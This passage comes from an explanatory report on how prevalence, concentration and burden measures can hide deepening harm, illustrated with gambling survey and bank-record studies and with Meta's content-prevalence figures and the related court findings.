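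A percentile does not require choosing a threshold of harm. The 90th percentile is the level that nine-tenths of people do not exceed. With only ten people, it lies between the ninth and tenth values in ascending order, and the midpoint of those values rises from 13% of income to 30%. Dividing that midpoint by the median gives a ratio that rises from about 9 to 20. *Out-of-Pocket Expenditures on Health* (Wagstaff, Eozenou and Smitz, 2023) includes this ratio among its measures of health spending in 146 countries.

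A percentile does not change when people beyond it get worse. Among 1,000 users, the nine heaviest could double their hours without affecting the 99th percentile, but average use within the top 1% would rise.

### Lorenz curves, top shares and the Gini coefficient

Concentration measures compare people's shares of a total. A Lorenz curve plots the share of all spending by the bottom 10% of spenders, the bottom 20%, and so on. If everyone spent the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In the example, the bottom 80% of people account for 28% of spending in the first year but only 14% in the second, so the curve falls further below the diagonal.

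A top share, such as the share of spending that comes from the top 10% of people, corresponds to a single point on this curve. The Gini coefficient summarises the whole curve as the area between it and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 if everyone spends the same amount and approaches 1 if one person in a large group does all the spending. With ten people, its maximum is 0.9.

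The Gini coefficient can also be calculated without drawing the curve, by dividing the average difference in spending between two people drawn at random by twice the average spending. The same person can be drawn twice. In the first year, the average difference is 4.48 percentage points and average spending is 3.6% of income, so the Gini coefficient is 4.48/7.2 = 0.62.

Both figures rise in the second year, as they should. But they can stay flat when harm grows, rise when nobody has got worse, or fall because harm has spread. The next table shows three other changes to the same ten people.

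| Situation | Headcount above 10% | Depth | Top 10%'s share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 0.06 | 39% | 0.62 |
| Everyone's first-year spending doubles | 20% | 0.32 | 39% | 0.62 |
| Ten very light users join in the first year | 10% | 0.03 | 70% | 0.78 |
| Second year | 20% | 0.40 | 57% | 0.73 |
| In the second year, the 3% spender also reaches 20% | 30% | 0.50 | 46% | 0.69 |

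When everyone's spending doubles, only the depth rises. The headcount and the two concentration measures stay the same, even though the two highest spenders now spend 24% and 28% of their income. A company could truthfully report that the rate and concentration of excessive spending had not changed while its worst-affected customers were spending twice as much.

The ten newcomers each spend 0.1% of their income, which raises the Gini coefficient to 0.78 even though none of the original users has changed. The share of the top 10% also jumps, because the top tenth of 20 people is two people instead of one. The size of the Gini increase depends on how little the newcomers spend. If they each spent 1%, the coefficient would be 0.57. For a fast-growing service, an analyst should therefore calculate concentration for a fixed cohort as well as for all current users.

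The newcomers also halve the depth, since they dilute it as they do a prevalence rate. Multiplying depth by the number of people gives the total excess, which the newcomers do not dilute. Foster and colleagues give an example from sub-Saharan Africa, where the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005 while their number grew from 212 million to 388 million.

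Like a cohort rate, depth can fall because people leave. If the person who spends 40% goes bankrupt and closes the account, depth drops from 0.40 to 0.11, the figure for the remaining nine. Foster and colleagues describe a proposal for cases where measured poverty falls because poor people die early. The statistician keeps them in the data until they would have reached a normal lifespan and assigns them the low incomes they would probably have had. This is hard to do because someone has to estimate those incomes.

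In the last row of the table, a third person has become a case, so harm has grown, but concentration falls because three people now share most of the spending instead of two. Two very different distributions of spending can also have the same Gini coefficient. It is 0.5 if half of all users do all the spending in equal amounts, and also 0.5 if a quarter of users do three-quarters of the spending, with equal spending within that quarter and within the rest.

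A Gini coefficient for use does not measure harm. A programmer may use an AI system all day and earn more because of it, while someone else may become dangerously deluded after a few hours. If most heavy users are programmers, a rising concentration of use could even be good news. To find out whether harm is concentrated in a small group, researchers need to measure harm for each person and calculate its concentration directly, or show that harm rises with use.

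Sen gave the Gini coefficient a more limited role. For a large number of poor people, Sen's index is H × [I + (1 − I) × G], where H is the headcount, I is the average shortfall as a share of the poverty line, and G is the Gini coefficient among the poor only. Inequality among the cases thus supplements their number and average severity but does not replace them.

### Burden and its weights

Money spent is only one kind of harm. To combine debt, lost sleep and suicidal thoughts in one total, an analyst has to decide how bad each is compared with the others. Epidemiologists do this for illness with years lived with disability. In its simplest form, the calculation for each condition is:

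Burden = number of cases × average duration in years × severity weight

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose in the example that spending 12% or 14% of income causes mild strain (weight 0.05), spending 20% causes serious anxiety (0.2), and spending 40% causes severe depression (0.5). If each condition lasts all year, the burden rises from 0.10 to 0.70 years. If the depression lasts only three months, the second year's burden is 0.325 years. Unlike a headcount, this total reflects severity and duration. It leaves out deaths, which epidemiologists count separately as years of life lost.

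The weights are open to dispute. An analyst who chose 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 would find that the burden rose threefold instead of sevenfold. The Global Burden of Disease study, the best-known project of this kind, at first relied on panels of health professionals for its weights. It later asked members of the public which of two people they considered healthier, and this change in method lowered the weight for blindness from about 0.6 to about 0.2. Critics objected that a blind person may be perfectly healthy and still face great difficulties. The same objection applies to many possible harms from AI, such as a broken marriage or a lost job, which are serious but aren't illnesses.

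People also disagree about whether many small harms can outweigh a few grave ones. Suppose 100 million people suffer a minor annoyance all year, and an analyst gives it a weight of 0.001. The burden is 100,000 years, the same as for 200,000 people with severe depression all year at a weight of 0.5. Some people accept that conclusion, while others would refuse to trade annoyance against severe depression at any rate. Giving the annoyance a weight of zero would remove all 100,000 years. Organisations that publish a burden should therefore list the number and duration of cases at each level of severity, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

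## What lay behind stable rates of problem gambling?

Gambling is the closest precedent for a flat rate that may hide growing harm. Researchers have surveyed problem gambling for decades, and in several places its prevalence barely changed while casinos, betting apps and online slot machines spread. Many gamblers now pay by card, so researchers can use bank records of each person's spending to measure depth and concentration as well as prevalence.

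### The case for stability

John Welte of the University at Buffalo and his colleagues interviewed 2,613 people in 1999–2000 and 2,963 in 2011–13 for two national telephone surveys in the United States (Wilde, 2014, *Expansion of gambling does not lead to more problem gamblers, study finds*). Online gambling grew quickly between the surveys, and several states legalised new forms of gambling. Yet the rate of problem gambling did not change significantly. It stayed between 3.5% and 5.5%, depending on the criteria, and the rate of pathological gambling, the more severe form, stayed between 1.0% and 2.4%.

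Surveys of this size could have missed a moderate rise. By the standard formula for survey size, they had an 80% chance of detecting an increase in problem gambling from 3.5% to about 5%, or in pathological gambling from 1% to about 1.9%. The British figures are uncertain for the same reason. Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues (2021), in *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, point out that the 2010 national survey estimated disordered gambling at 0.7% to 0.9% of the population from fewer than 100 cases among 7,756 people. A second survey of that size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.9% only if the rate had reached about 1.4%.

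Americans were also gambling less by the time of Welte's second survey. The share who had gambled in the past year fell from 82.2% to 76.9%, and those who gambled did so on an average of 53.7 days a year, down from 59.9. Across all respondents, the average fell from about 49 days a year to about 41, a drop of about 16%. Because people gambled less even as opportunities to gamble grew, the stable rate is weak evidence about what happens when people gamble more. Welte suggested that the recession had hurt casinos, or that a population adapts to new forms of gambling after an initial rise in problems.

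Supporters of legal betting have extended the argument to the years after 2018, when the US Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on sports betting. Reason Foundation's *New data shows no surge in problem gambling following sports betting expansion* argues that about 1% of adults worldwide have a gambling disorder, that another 2–3% are at risk, and that these shares have been steady for decades. It cites Maryland as one example, where the rate fell from 3.4% in 2010, when the state had no casinos, to 1.9% in 2017, when it had six.

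Reason also relies on an American Consumer Institute report that used household survey data from 2015 and 2023. According to Reason, people spent an average of $60 a year on gambling in states without legal sports betting, $65 in states with in-person betting only, and $28.50 in states with both in-person and online betting. But the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Why Banning Sports Betting Isn't the Answer* includes a passage from the report that describes changes in spending, so the three figures may be increases in spending rather than total spending.

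If these figures are levels, the surveyed households must have left out much of what they lost. Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024), in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling*, used the revenue that operators report to state regulators. They found that legalising online sports betting without online casinos brought in about $3 to $4 per resident per month, or $36 to $48 a year.

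### How a questionnaire defines a problem gambler

Many surveys use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions about a person's gambling, usually over the past year. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", so the total falls between 0 and 27. A score of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. Some researchers count everyone who scores at least 3 as a problem gambler, which produces a much higher rate. The American Psychiatric Association instead uses a list of nine symptoms, including chasing losses, lying about gambling, and losing a relationship or a job. A person with at least four symptoms in a year may receive a diagnosis of gambling disorder.

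Neither method sets a limit on how much a person may lose. This is reasonable because a loss of £200 a month can be trivial for one household and ruinous for another. But someone who scores 8 after losing a month's wages and 20 a year later after losing the family home counts as one case both times, even though the questionnaire records the change.

### Surveys that found a rise

More recent surveys in Maryland contradict Reason's example. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Disordering Gambling Rises in Maryland After Mobile Sports Betting Legalization* reports that disordered gambling rose from 4% of adults to 5.7% in 2024. The share of adults who bet on sports online had risen from 3% to 12% over about two years. The 2024 survey found 207 cases among more than 3,600 respondents, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance if the earlier survey was of similar size. However,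 the rate had already doubled from 1.9% in 2017 to 4% before mobile betting arrived, so something else, perhaps a change in survey methods, must also affect these figures.

In Massachusetts, the result depends on whom researchers survey. UMass Amherst surveyed the general population in 2013–14 and again in 2021–22, before and after three casinos opened, and found no significant change in problem gambling, which affected about 2% of adults both times. The same team also surveyed monthly gamblers in online panels, made up of people who have signed up to answer web surveys. The share of these gamblers with gambling problems rose from 12.7% in 2014 to 20.9% in 2022 and 25.6% in 2023. Across four panels between 2022 and 2024, the share reporting harm to family or relationships rose from 13.9% to 27.2%.

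Both sets of results could be right, because the panel rates are for monthly gamblers, a much smaller group than all adults. The later panels also cover the period after Massachusetts introduced legal sports betting in 2023, which the population surveys do not. But the panel rate had already risen by two-thirds between 2014 and 2022, while the population rate was flat. Regular gamblers' problems may have got worse during those years. Casual players may also have stopped gambling every month, leaving a more troubled group behind, or different people may have joined the panels.

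Volberg, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Current Trends in Gambling, Sports Betting and Problem Gambling in Massachusetts, 2022-2024*, acknowledge that online panels do not represent the population, but recommend them as a supplement to population surveys, which have become expensive and infrequent. Rachel Volberg, who leads the project, described the panels to the public radio station WSHU (2024) as a kind of early-warning system, and argued that efforts to reduce harm should not wait for the next population survey to confirm the trend. That seems reasonable for prevention decisions, but the panels cannot show how many people in the state are affected.

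The same project followed a group of Massachusetts residents, and 2.4% of them became problem gamblers during the follow-up period, according to Medical Xpress (2018). If prevalence stayed near 2%, a similar number of people must have recovered. As in Sweden, the problem gamblers in one survey were largely different people from those in the next. It was unclear why so many people became problem gamblers, because the availability of legal gambling had not changed significantly.

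### The heaviest gamblers in bank records

Muggleton and colleagues drew a random sample of 102,195 customers of Lloyds, the UK's largest retail bank, who had used their accounts in every month of 2018. They added up each person's card payments to betting companies, casinos and lotteries. About 43% had made at least one payment. The median gambler spent £125 over the year, or about 0.5% of total spending, while the mean was £1,345. The top 10% of gamblers each spent more than £1,800, and the top 1% gambled more than 58% of their income.

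A second dataset gives almost the same picture of the typical gambler. *Across the Bettor-Verse* (Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2022 bank transactions of 1,030,788 users of a British credit-scoring service, of whom 650,502 gambled. The median gambler deposited 0.53% of income and lost £95 over the year. A few groups, each about 3% of gamblers, had far more deposits, larger deposits or larger losses than the rest. People in these groups used five or six gambling companies, while the median gambler used two. A single company's records would therefore understate how much its heaviest customers gamble.

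The British top 1% probably lost much less than 58% of their income, because that figure is based on gross payments. Suppose someone deposits £100, wins, withdraws £100 and deposits it again the following week. The bank records show £200 in payments to the betting company, though the person may have lost nothing. In the American data that Taylor and colleagues used, the average gambler deposited $1,375 over almost five years and withdrew $742, so deposits were more than twice the net spending of $633. Of the 43 people who had deposited more than $500,000 each, ten had withdrawn more than they put in. However, the British bank data omit cash and payments through services such as PayPal, which would make the true figure higher.

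Taylor and colleagues subtracted withdrawals and still found strong concentration. The 3% of gamblers with the highest net spending provided about half of the industry's net revenue. The total amount wagered, which the industry calls the handle, would be a poor substitute for either measure. Sports bettors won back 92.3% of it on average, so $100 in bets cost them $7.70.

Heavy gambling is also associated with harm outside the betting account. After adjusting for age, gender and income, Muggleton and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point increase in gambling's share of spending was associated with a 51.5% higher rate of taking payday loans and a 97.5% higher rate of missing a mortgage payment. Many of the associations grew stronger once gambling exceeded about 3.6% of monthly spending. In a larger dataset of 6.5 million customers, those who gambled 30% of their annual spending had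 about a one-third higher risk of dying within five years. Among 44-year-old women, for example, the risk was 69 in 10,000 instead of 50.

These are associations, as Muggleton and colleagues emphasise. Gambling may lead to debt, debt may lead people to gamble in the hope of paying it off, and depression or unemployment may lead to both. The researchers compared gambling in one month with financial outcomes in the next, but this does not settle the direction of causation because most people's gambling changes slowly. About half of the heaviest gamblers in 2015 were already gambling heavily three years earlier. But of the 2,168 people who spent more than 10% of their outgoings on gambling in the second quarter of 2015, 6.9% had not gambled at all six months earlier.

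### Why surveys miss the heaviest spenders

Surveys include few people from the top 1% of gamblers. If 43% of the 7,756 respondents in the 2010 British survey had gambled, only about 33 would have been in that group. Muggleton and colleagues add that people with gambling problems may conceal them, cannot reliably report what they spend, and are more likely to drop out of studies that follow people over time.

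Even when heavy spenders take part, a survey's answer options can hide how much they spend. Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers*, criticise an analysis of British survey data in which the top answer was "£501 or more" for ten forms of gambling and "£1,001 or more" for another five. The analysts treated these answers as exactly £501 and £1,001. Someone who spent £5,000 in a month on betting machines would be recorded as spending £501, even if they later doubled that amount. The analysis attributed between 1.5% and 27.2% of spending to problem gamblers, depending on the game, and these shares are probably too low.

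### How much of the money comes from problem gamblers?

Fiedler and colleagues used surveys from France, Québec and Germany that let respondents report any amount of spending. The Gini coefficient of gambling spending was between 0.80 and 0.88. In France, problem gamblers, here including people at moderate risk, made up 4.8% of gamblers and accounted for 40% of spending. In Québec, they made up 2.7% of gamblers and accounted for about 31% of spending.

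The results for individual games in Québec show how little prevalence can reveal about spending:

| Game | Problem gamblers among players | Their share of spending | Gini coefficient, all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports betting | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0.82 |
| Poker | 8.0% | 43.6% | 0.86 |
| Other table games | 8.3% | 44.1% | 0.89 |
| Slot machines | 8.7% | 76.3% | 0.93 |

Problem gamblers provided a sixth of the money in sports betting and three-quarters of the money in slot machines. A regulator who looked only at prevalence would miss this difference and judge these four games about equally risky. The exact shares are uncertain because only about 18 of the sports bettors and 87 of the slot machine players were problem gamblers.

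Across twelve combinations of game and place in France and Québec, the Gini coefficient of spending was not significantly correlated with the prevalence of problem gambling, but it was strongly correlated with problem gamblers' share of spending (r = 0.73). Fiedler and colleagues conclude that problem gambling causes much of the concentration, and that regulators could use the Gini coefficient as an additional warning sign. The evidence for causation is weak because the Gini coefficient and the spending share come from the same answers about spending. A few very large answers from problem gamblers would raise both, whatever the reason for the spending. The correlation still supports using a high Gini coefficient to choose which games to investigate first, since operators and regulators usually know what customers spend but not who has a gambling problem.

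The share of gambling spending that comes from higher-risk gamblers can be unstable. In *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022) surveyed regular British sports bettors about the three months before the pandemic and again about August to October 2020. The proportion who scored at least 3 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) barely changed, from 13.1% to 14.1%, but their share of all gambling spending rose from 28.5% to 43.5%.

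This group's total spending barely changed, which suggests that this is not a clear case of harm deepening behind a flat rate. Multiplying the number of people by their average spending gives about £512,000 in the first period and £503,000 in the second. Everyone else's spending fell by half, from about £1.29 million to £650,000. Most of that fall came from low-risk gamblers, whose average dropped from £818 to £275. The sample had shrunk, some people had moved between groups, and a few respondents had reported very large sums. One person's answer of at least £100,000 made up more than two-fifths of all reported spending on online casinos in the first period. Wardle and colleagues repeated the analysis without the largest answers and found broadly similar patterns for most activities, though not for online betting on horses and dogs.

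The amounts are also gross spending, because many people report what they staked rather than what they lost. The study does support a large difference between games. People who scored at least 3 made up about a third of online casino players and around 90% of spending in both periods, while their share of lottery spending was barely higher than their share of lottery players.

### Counting people above a share of income

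Taylor and colleagues proposed a measure that takes account of what people can afford. They call it the Rate of Irresponsible Gambling, or RIG:

RIGx = potential gamblers whose net gambling spending in a month exceeds x% of income / all potential gamblers

Net spending is deposits minus withdrawals. Potential gamblers are people who used their cards regularly in every year from 2019 to 2023 and made at least one payment to an online gambling company in that period. There were 717,724 of them, and the researchers knew the income of about a third. Most potential gamblers did not gamble in a typical month, but the denominator includes them as spending zero, which makes RIG1 much lower. In an average month in which they gambled, 43% of people spent more than 1% of their income, but the monthly RIG1 never exceeded 4.4%.

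The 1% threshold comes from the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction, which reviewed 11 surveys that followed people over time and found that harm increased more steeply above that level. Taylor and colleagues also used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15%. They compared 14 states that legalised online gambling with 18 that made no relevant change, and used the second group and each state's own history to predict what would have happened without legalisation. The last column of the table divides the estimated effect by the average in the comparison states.

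| Threshold | Monthly rate in comparison states | Increase due to legalisation | Increase relative to comparison states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of income | 2.45% | 2.88 points | 118% |
| 5% of income | 0.69% | 0.89 points | 129% |
| 10% of income | 0.46% | 0.53 points | 115% |
| 15% of income | 0.22% | 0.23 points | 105% |

The rates at the higher thresholds rose by roughly the same proportion as the rate at 1%. They should have risen proportionally more if legalisation had mainly led heavy gamblers to gamble more. Over the same period, legalisation raised the share of potential gamblers who gambled in a given month by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with an average share of 8.8% in the comparison states. These figures suggest that most of the increase came from more people gambling, or the same people gambling in more months, with a similar spread of spending.

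Michigan may be an exception. It legalised both online casino games and online sports betting, and the share of people above 1% of income rose by 3.8 points, about one and a half times the comparison rate. The share above 15% rose by 0.7 points, more than three times the comparison rate. But Connecticut also legalised both, and its increase at 15% was only about 0.3 points. Two states are too few to establish that online casinos lead people to gamble more heavily, though Michigan's result is consistent with the concentration of casino spending in Britain.

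### Deeper harm or simply more gambling?

The best-known results come from a later version of the study, which found that legalisation raised gambling spending by 369% and the rate of irresponsible gambling by 372%, according to Sports Law Expert's *Sports Betting Boom*. Because the two increases are almost the same, they cannot alone show whether people were gambling more heavily.

Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 gamble, and two of them spend more than 1% of their income on it. If 40 more people start gambling and spend in the same pattern, total spending and the number of people above the threshold both rise fivefold. The same would happen if nobody new started and the original ten each spent five times as much, putting all ten above the threshold. To tell whether more people are gambling or the same people are spending more, an analyst needs the number of gamblers and the average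 excess above the threshold.

Large percentage increases can also come from small baselines. An earlier version, *The Effects of Sports Betting Legalization on Irresponsible Gambling* (2025), found that monthly spending per person rose by 633%, from $0.69 to $5.06. It also found that the share of people spending more than 1% of their income rose by 400%, from 0.2% to 1.0%, or eight more people in every thousand. That 0.2% baseline is far below the 2.45% in the 2024 version, probably in large part because the researchers had widened the denominator beyond potential gamblers.

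The latest version, *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk* (McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur, revised April 2026), covers 1.2 million people and measures spending over three-month periods. It finds that spending rose by $3.64 per person per month and that the share of people spending more than 1% of their income rose by 0.78 percentage points. The percentage-point increase is nearly the same as in the 2025 version, so it is a better figure to quote than any of the percentages.

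McCarthy and colleagues also broke down this average. About 42% of the increase came from people who exceeded the threshold in consecutive three-month periods. This part kept growing throughout the study, while the number of people who exceeded the threshold only once declined, so the overall effect remained roughly stable. For example, if 100 people exceed the threshold each quarter, they might at first be mostly different people who each have one expensive quarter, and later mostly the same people every time. The rate would be the same, but the losses would fall on fewer households for longer.

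This is the clearest evidence in the gambling data that a problem can worsen while a measured rate stays flat, although the rate here is of spending, not the prevalence of a disorder. People who repeatedly exceeded the threshold were more likely to have low incomes or to have gambled before the launch. New users accounted for about a fifth of the increase in participation but less than 12% of the increase in spending, and their contribution faded within months.

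Whether legalisation had a larger effect on people with low or high incomes depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or relative to existing rates. Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024), in *Sports Betting Policy Effects on Irresponsible Gambling*, report that legalisation raised the share of people spending more than 1% of their income on gambling by 5.0 points in the low-income group and 2.3 points in the high-income group. At the 10% threshold, the point increase was about five times larger in the low-income group. The relative increase was larger in the high-income group, because the low-income group's rate in the comparison states was more than seven times higher (0.91% compared with 0.12%). Points are more useful here because they show how many more people in each group are spending a dangerous share of their income.

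### Is high spending itself a harm?

Measuring harm by spending can lead to a circular argument, because it counts spending as harmful even when customers choose it and enjoy it. If researchers define harm as spending more than 1% of income, every policy that makes gambling more popular will appear harmful, even if the additional gamblers can easily afford it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they do not observe gambling problems directly. To avoid the circularity, researchers need to look for harm in data that do not include gambling spending.

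Some of this evidence comes from household finances. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) compared households in states that legalised online sports betting at different times. After legalisation, households saved less, and those already short of money had more credit card debt and overdrafts. Each additional dollar spent on online sports betting reduced net savings by $0.99 on average and by $3.07 in households with low savings, according to a summary by the University of Michigan (2026). Recorded bets alone cannot account for the $3.07 reduction. It might include unrecorded bets or further borrowing, and the estimate might also be imprecise.

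*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Betting*, by Hollenbeck and colleagues, uses credit records for about 7 million people. The University of Michigan reports that within four years of online betting becoming legal, average credit scores fell by almost 1% while bankruptcies rose by 25–30%. Bankruptcies can rise this much while the average score barely moves because few people go bankrupt in any year and most people are unaffected. A reader who saw only the average score would call the damage slight.

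There is also some evidence of harm to health. Dasgupta (2026), in *Gambling and Substance Use*, found that legal online sports betting made binge drinking about 10% more frequent among young men. A count of binge drinkers could miss this increase because it was in how often the men drank heavily. Dasgupta found no discernible effect on smoking.

Taylor and colleagues found no increase in suicides, but this is only partly reassuring. They cite research in which about 4% of suicides were related to gambling, so even if such deaths doubled, the total would rise by only about 4%. Their least precise estimate could rule out an increase of 16% but not one of 4%. Calls to gambling helplines rose significantly under four of the five kinds of policy they studied. Calls can rise because more people are in trouble or because more people know where to get help, and the organisation that runs the main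 national helpline warns against using its figures to estimate prevalence.

The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) objects on different grounds, arguing that people have mostly switched from one form of gambling to another. Net spending on legal sports betting in the United States rose from $920 million in 2019 to $13.7 billion in 2024, but gambling as a whole stayed flat as a share of consumer spending, at 1.04% in 2024.

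Gambling's share of national spending is too coarse a measure to settle the matter. Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so the additional $12.8 billion in sports betting would have raised that share by only about 0.06 percentage points even if none of it replaced other gambling. The share would also stay the same if casual players spent less and heavy gamblers spent more by the same amount. Baker and colleagues tracked individual households and found that sports betting did not displace other gambling. Their finding is stronger evidence about displacement than a national total, though it covers only the households in their data.

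### Did harm grow while the rate was flat?

None of these studies found both a stable rate of problem gambling and deepening harm in the same population over the same years. Welte's surveys ended before American sports betting expanded. Muggleton and colleagues found extreme concentration in 2018, but their figures for the top 1% do not show whether it was any less extreme in 2010. McCarthy and colleagues followed spending over time but had no questionnaire scores. The Swedish surveys come closest, because the share of people with severe problems doubled while the broader rate fell, but that doubling rests on a few dozen cases.

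We therefore can't establish from the bank data or the stable rates whether problem gamblers got worse over those decades. The rates are inconclusive because a person's losses can multiply without affecting the count, and the surveys were too small to follow the people who lost most. To settle the question, researchers would have to link questionnaire scores to spending records and do so again every few years. Linking them is feasible. Taylor and colleagues describe a Norwegian study that matched gamblers' answers on the PGSI with their spending records at the state gambling monopoly, and found that the risk of harm rose rapidly once spending passed about 1% of median household income.

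## What did social media prevalence figures leave out?

Meta's enforcement reports count views of rule-breaking content, whereas gambling surveys count people. The reports give a separate prevalence figure for each type of violation. Meta (2022) put bullying and harassment at 0.08% of views on Facebook and 0.04% to 0.05% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2022. Even at these rates, most users could see such material every week.

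### From views to people

Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) explains that reviewers across different languages and regions label the sampled views for hate speech. According to Facebook, the resulting figure includes posts that nobody noticed, posts that people saw before anyone reported them, posts still waiting for review, and posts that moderators wrongly left up.

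Even specialists can misread prevalence. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes it as the number of violations divided by the total amount of content on the platform, which would be a rate per post rather than per view.

Suppose that 0.05% of views go to bullying. That is one view in 2,000, so a person who sees 500 items a day comes across bullying every four days on average. In a week, this person sees 3,500 items. If bullying turns up at random, the chance of seeing it at least once in the week is:

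1 − (1 − 0.0005)^3,500 ≈ 83%

For someone who sees only 100 items a day, the chance is about 30%. If everybody doubled their time on the app, they would see twice as much bullying, but its prevalence would still be 0.05%.

The figure also counts every view equally, so an insult seen by a stranger scrolling past adds as much as the same insult seen by the teenager it was aimed at.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

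Instagram also had data on users' experiences. Arturo Bejar, an engineer who led Facebook's work on user protection until 2015, returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. His team created a recurring survey, Bad Emotional Experience Feedback, that asked roughly 238,000 users what had happened to them in the previous seven days, according to The Record.

Bejar (2023) gave a US Senate subcommittee some of the results in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*. Among users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% reported being bullied on Instagram in the past week, 39.4% comparing themselves unfavourably with others, and 24.4% receiving unwanted advances. The research team later lowered the last figure to 13%. The comparison figure is also uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* reports that more than a fifth of users under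 16 felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts. The difference may reflect another revision or a differently worded question.

Few of these experiences reached Meta's moderators. Bejar told the company's leaders in 2021 that 51% of users had a negative experience every week, that 1% of those users reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. At those rates, out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a negative experience in a week, 51 would report the content, and about one would get it taken down.

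Meta's two bullying figures could both be accurate because they measure different things. The survey figure is the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who said they had been targets of bullying (21.8%), while the official figure is the share of views, across users of all ages, that contained bullying (0.05%). In the example above, a prevalence of 0.05% meant that 83% of people saw bullying in a week. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Meta understated the problem four-hundredfold.

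The more important difference is what counts as harm. During Bejar's earlier period at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems users reported did not break the company's rules. In half of the cases teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to staff. A photo of a party can hurt the one classmate who wasn't invited, but no reviewer who sees it in a random sample would label it a violation. Better sampling would not help, because the rules exclude most of what upset people.

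The survey's results are also prevalence rates, so a teenager who received one nasty comment and another who received threats every night each count as one case. Bejar's team had already found a way to record the difference. Before 2015, Facebook's reporting tool asked teenagers what had happened, what emotion they felt and how intense it was. By the end of that work, 82% of teenagers completed the questions, whereas 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds had completed an early version.

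### What emerged in court

In 2026, courts began to examine whether Meta's published figures had informed the public. In March, a New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. In August, the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) finds that the prevalence figures did not sufficiently disclose the risks to young users.

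The judge cited Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, who testified that the enforcement reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems", not how common those problems are. This criticism applies more to counts of removed posts than to prevalence, which is estimated from a sample that includes posts Meta's systems missed. But Lubin is right that teenagers cannot learn from the reports how often users face problems such as sexual exploitation. The figures measure rule-breaking content and average it over everyone on the platform, but according to an internal Meta presentation from 2023, "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults".

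Other evidence in the case shows that Meta could measure intensity of use. A 2022 internal presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when they would probably otherwise have slept. The top 1% of New Mexico teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, though the court also found that few adolescents in the state use Facebook. Heavy or late-night use would not in itself affect the rate of rule-breaking views, because the content teenagers see may break no rule.

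The court linked the platforms to illness using an estimate of how much harm social media had caused. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and the medical literature to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that research has not definitively established that social media causes such harm. The judge sided with Ward, but his estimate is less secure than the survey rates. It adjusts only for differences between students that the survey recorded, and it covers all social media, including YouTube and TikTok, which more teenagers use every day than Meta's platforms.

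Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data* reports from a separate trial in California that Instagram's lawyers removed such data from a presentation on teen safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri testified that he had not known about the removal. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta then settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement restricts teenagers' late-night access and daily time on the apps, so it targets intensity of use, which the prevalence figures leave out.

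A company that surveys its users may thus be creating evidence against itself, a risk it could avoid by not asking. This is a good argument for Bejar's proposal that regulators require every large platform to run the same kind of survey and publish the results each quarter, broken down by age and by the part of the service where the harm occurred.

### Misinformation and the most exposed users

Prevalence figures also leave out how concentrated exposure is. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on false and extremist content and found that average exposure is low, with most of it among a small group of people strongly motivated to seek it out. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8%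 of exposure to extremist channels.

The table applies the Twitter pattern to the earlier example. A thousand people each see 3,500 items a week, and 0.05% of their combined views, or 1,750, go to content that breaks the rules.

| | Views fall at random | 1% of people receive 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| People who see at least one in the week | 83% | about 30% |
| Average per person in the most exposed 1% | about 2 (any ten people) | 140 |
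| Average per person among everyone else | about 2 | 0.35 |

In the second case, most people see no objectionable items all week, while ten people see 20 a day. If a platform published only the first row, its readers could not tell which case applied.

Large raw counts mislead in the other direction. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and the press widely repeated that number. But those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Budak and colleagues argue that focusing on such totals distracts from the people with the most extreme exposure, among whom they think real-world harm is most likely. They recommend that platforms and researchers develop measures of exposure for this group, and that platforms be held accountable for features that help producers of harmful content reach and profit from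 it.

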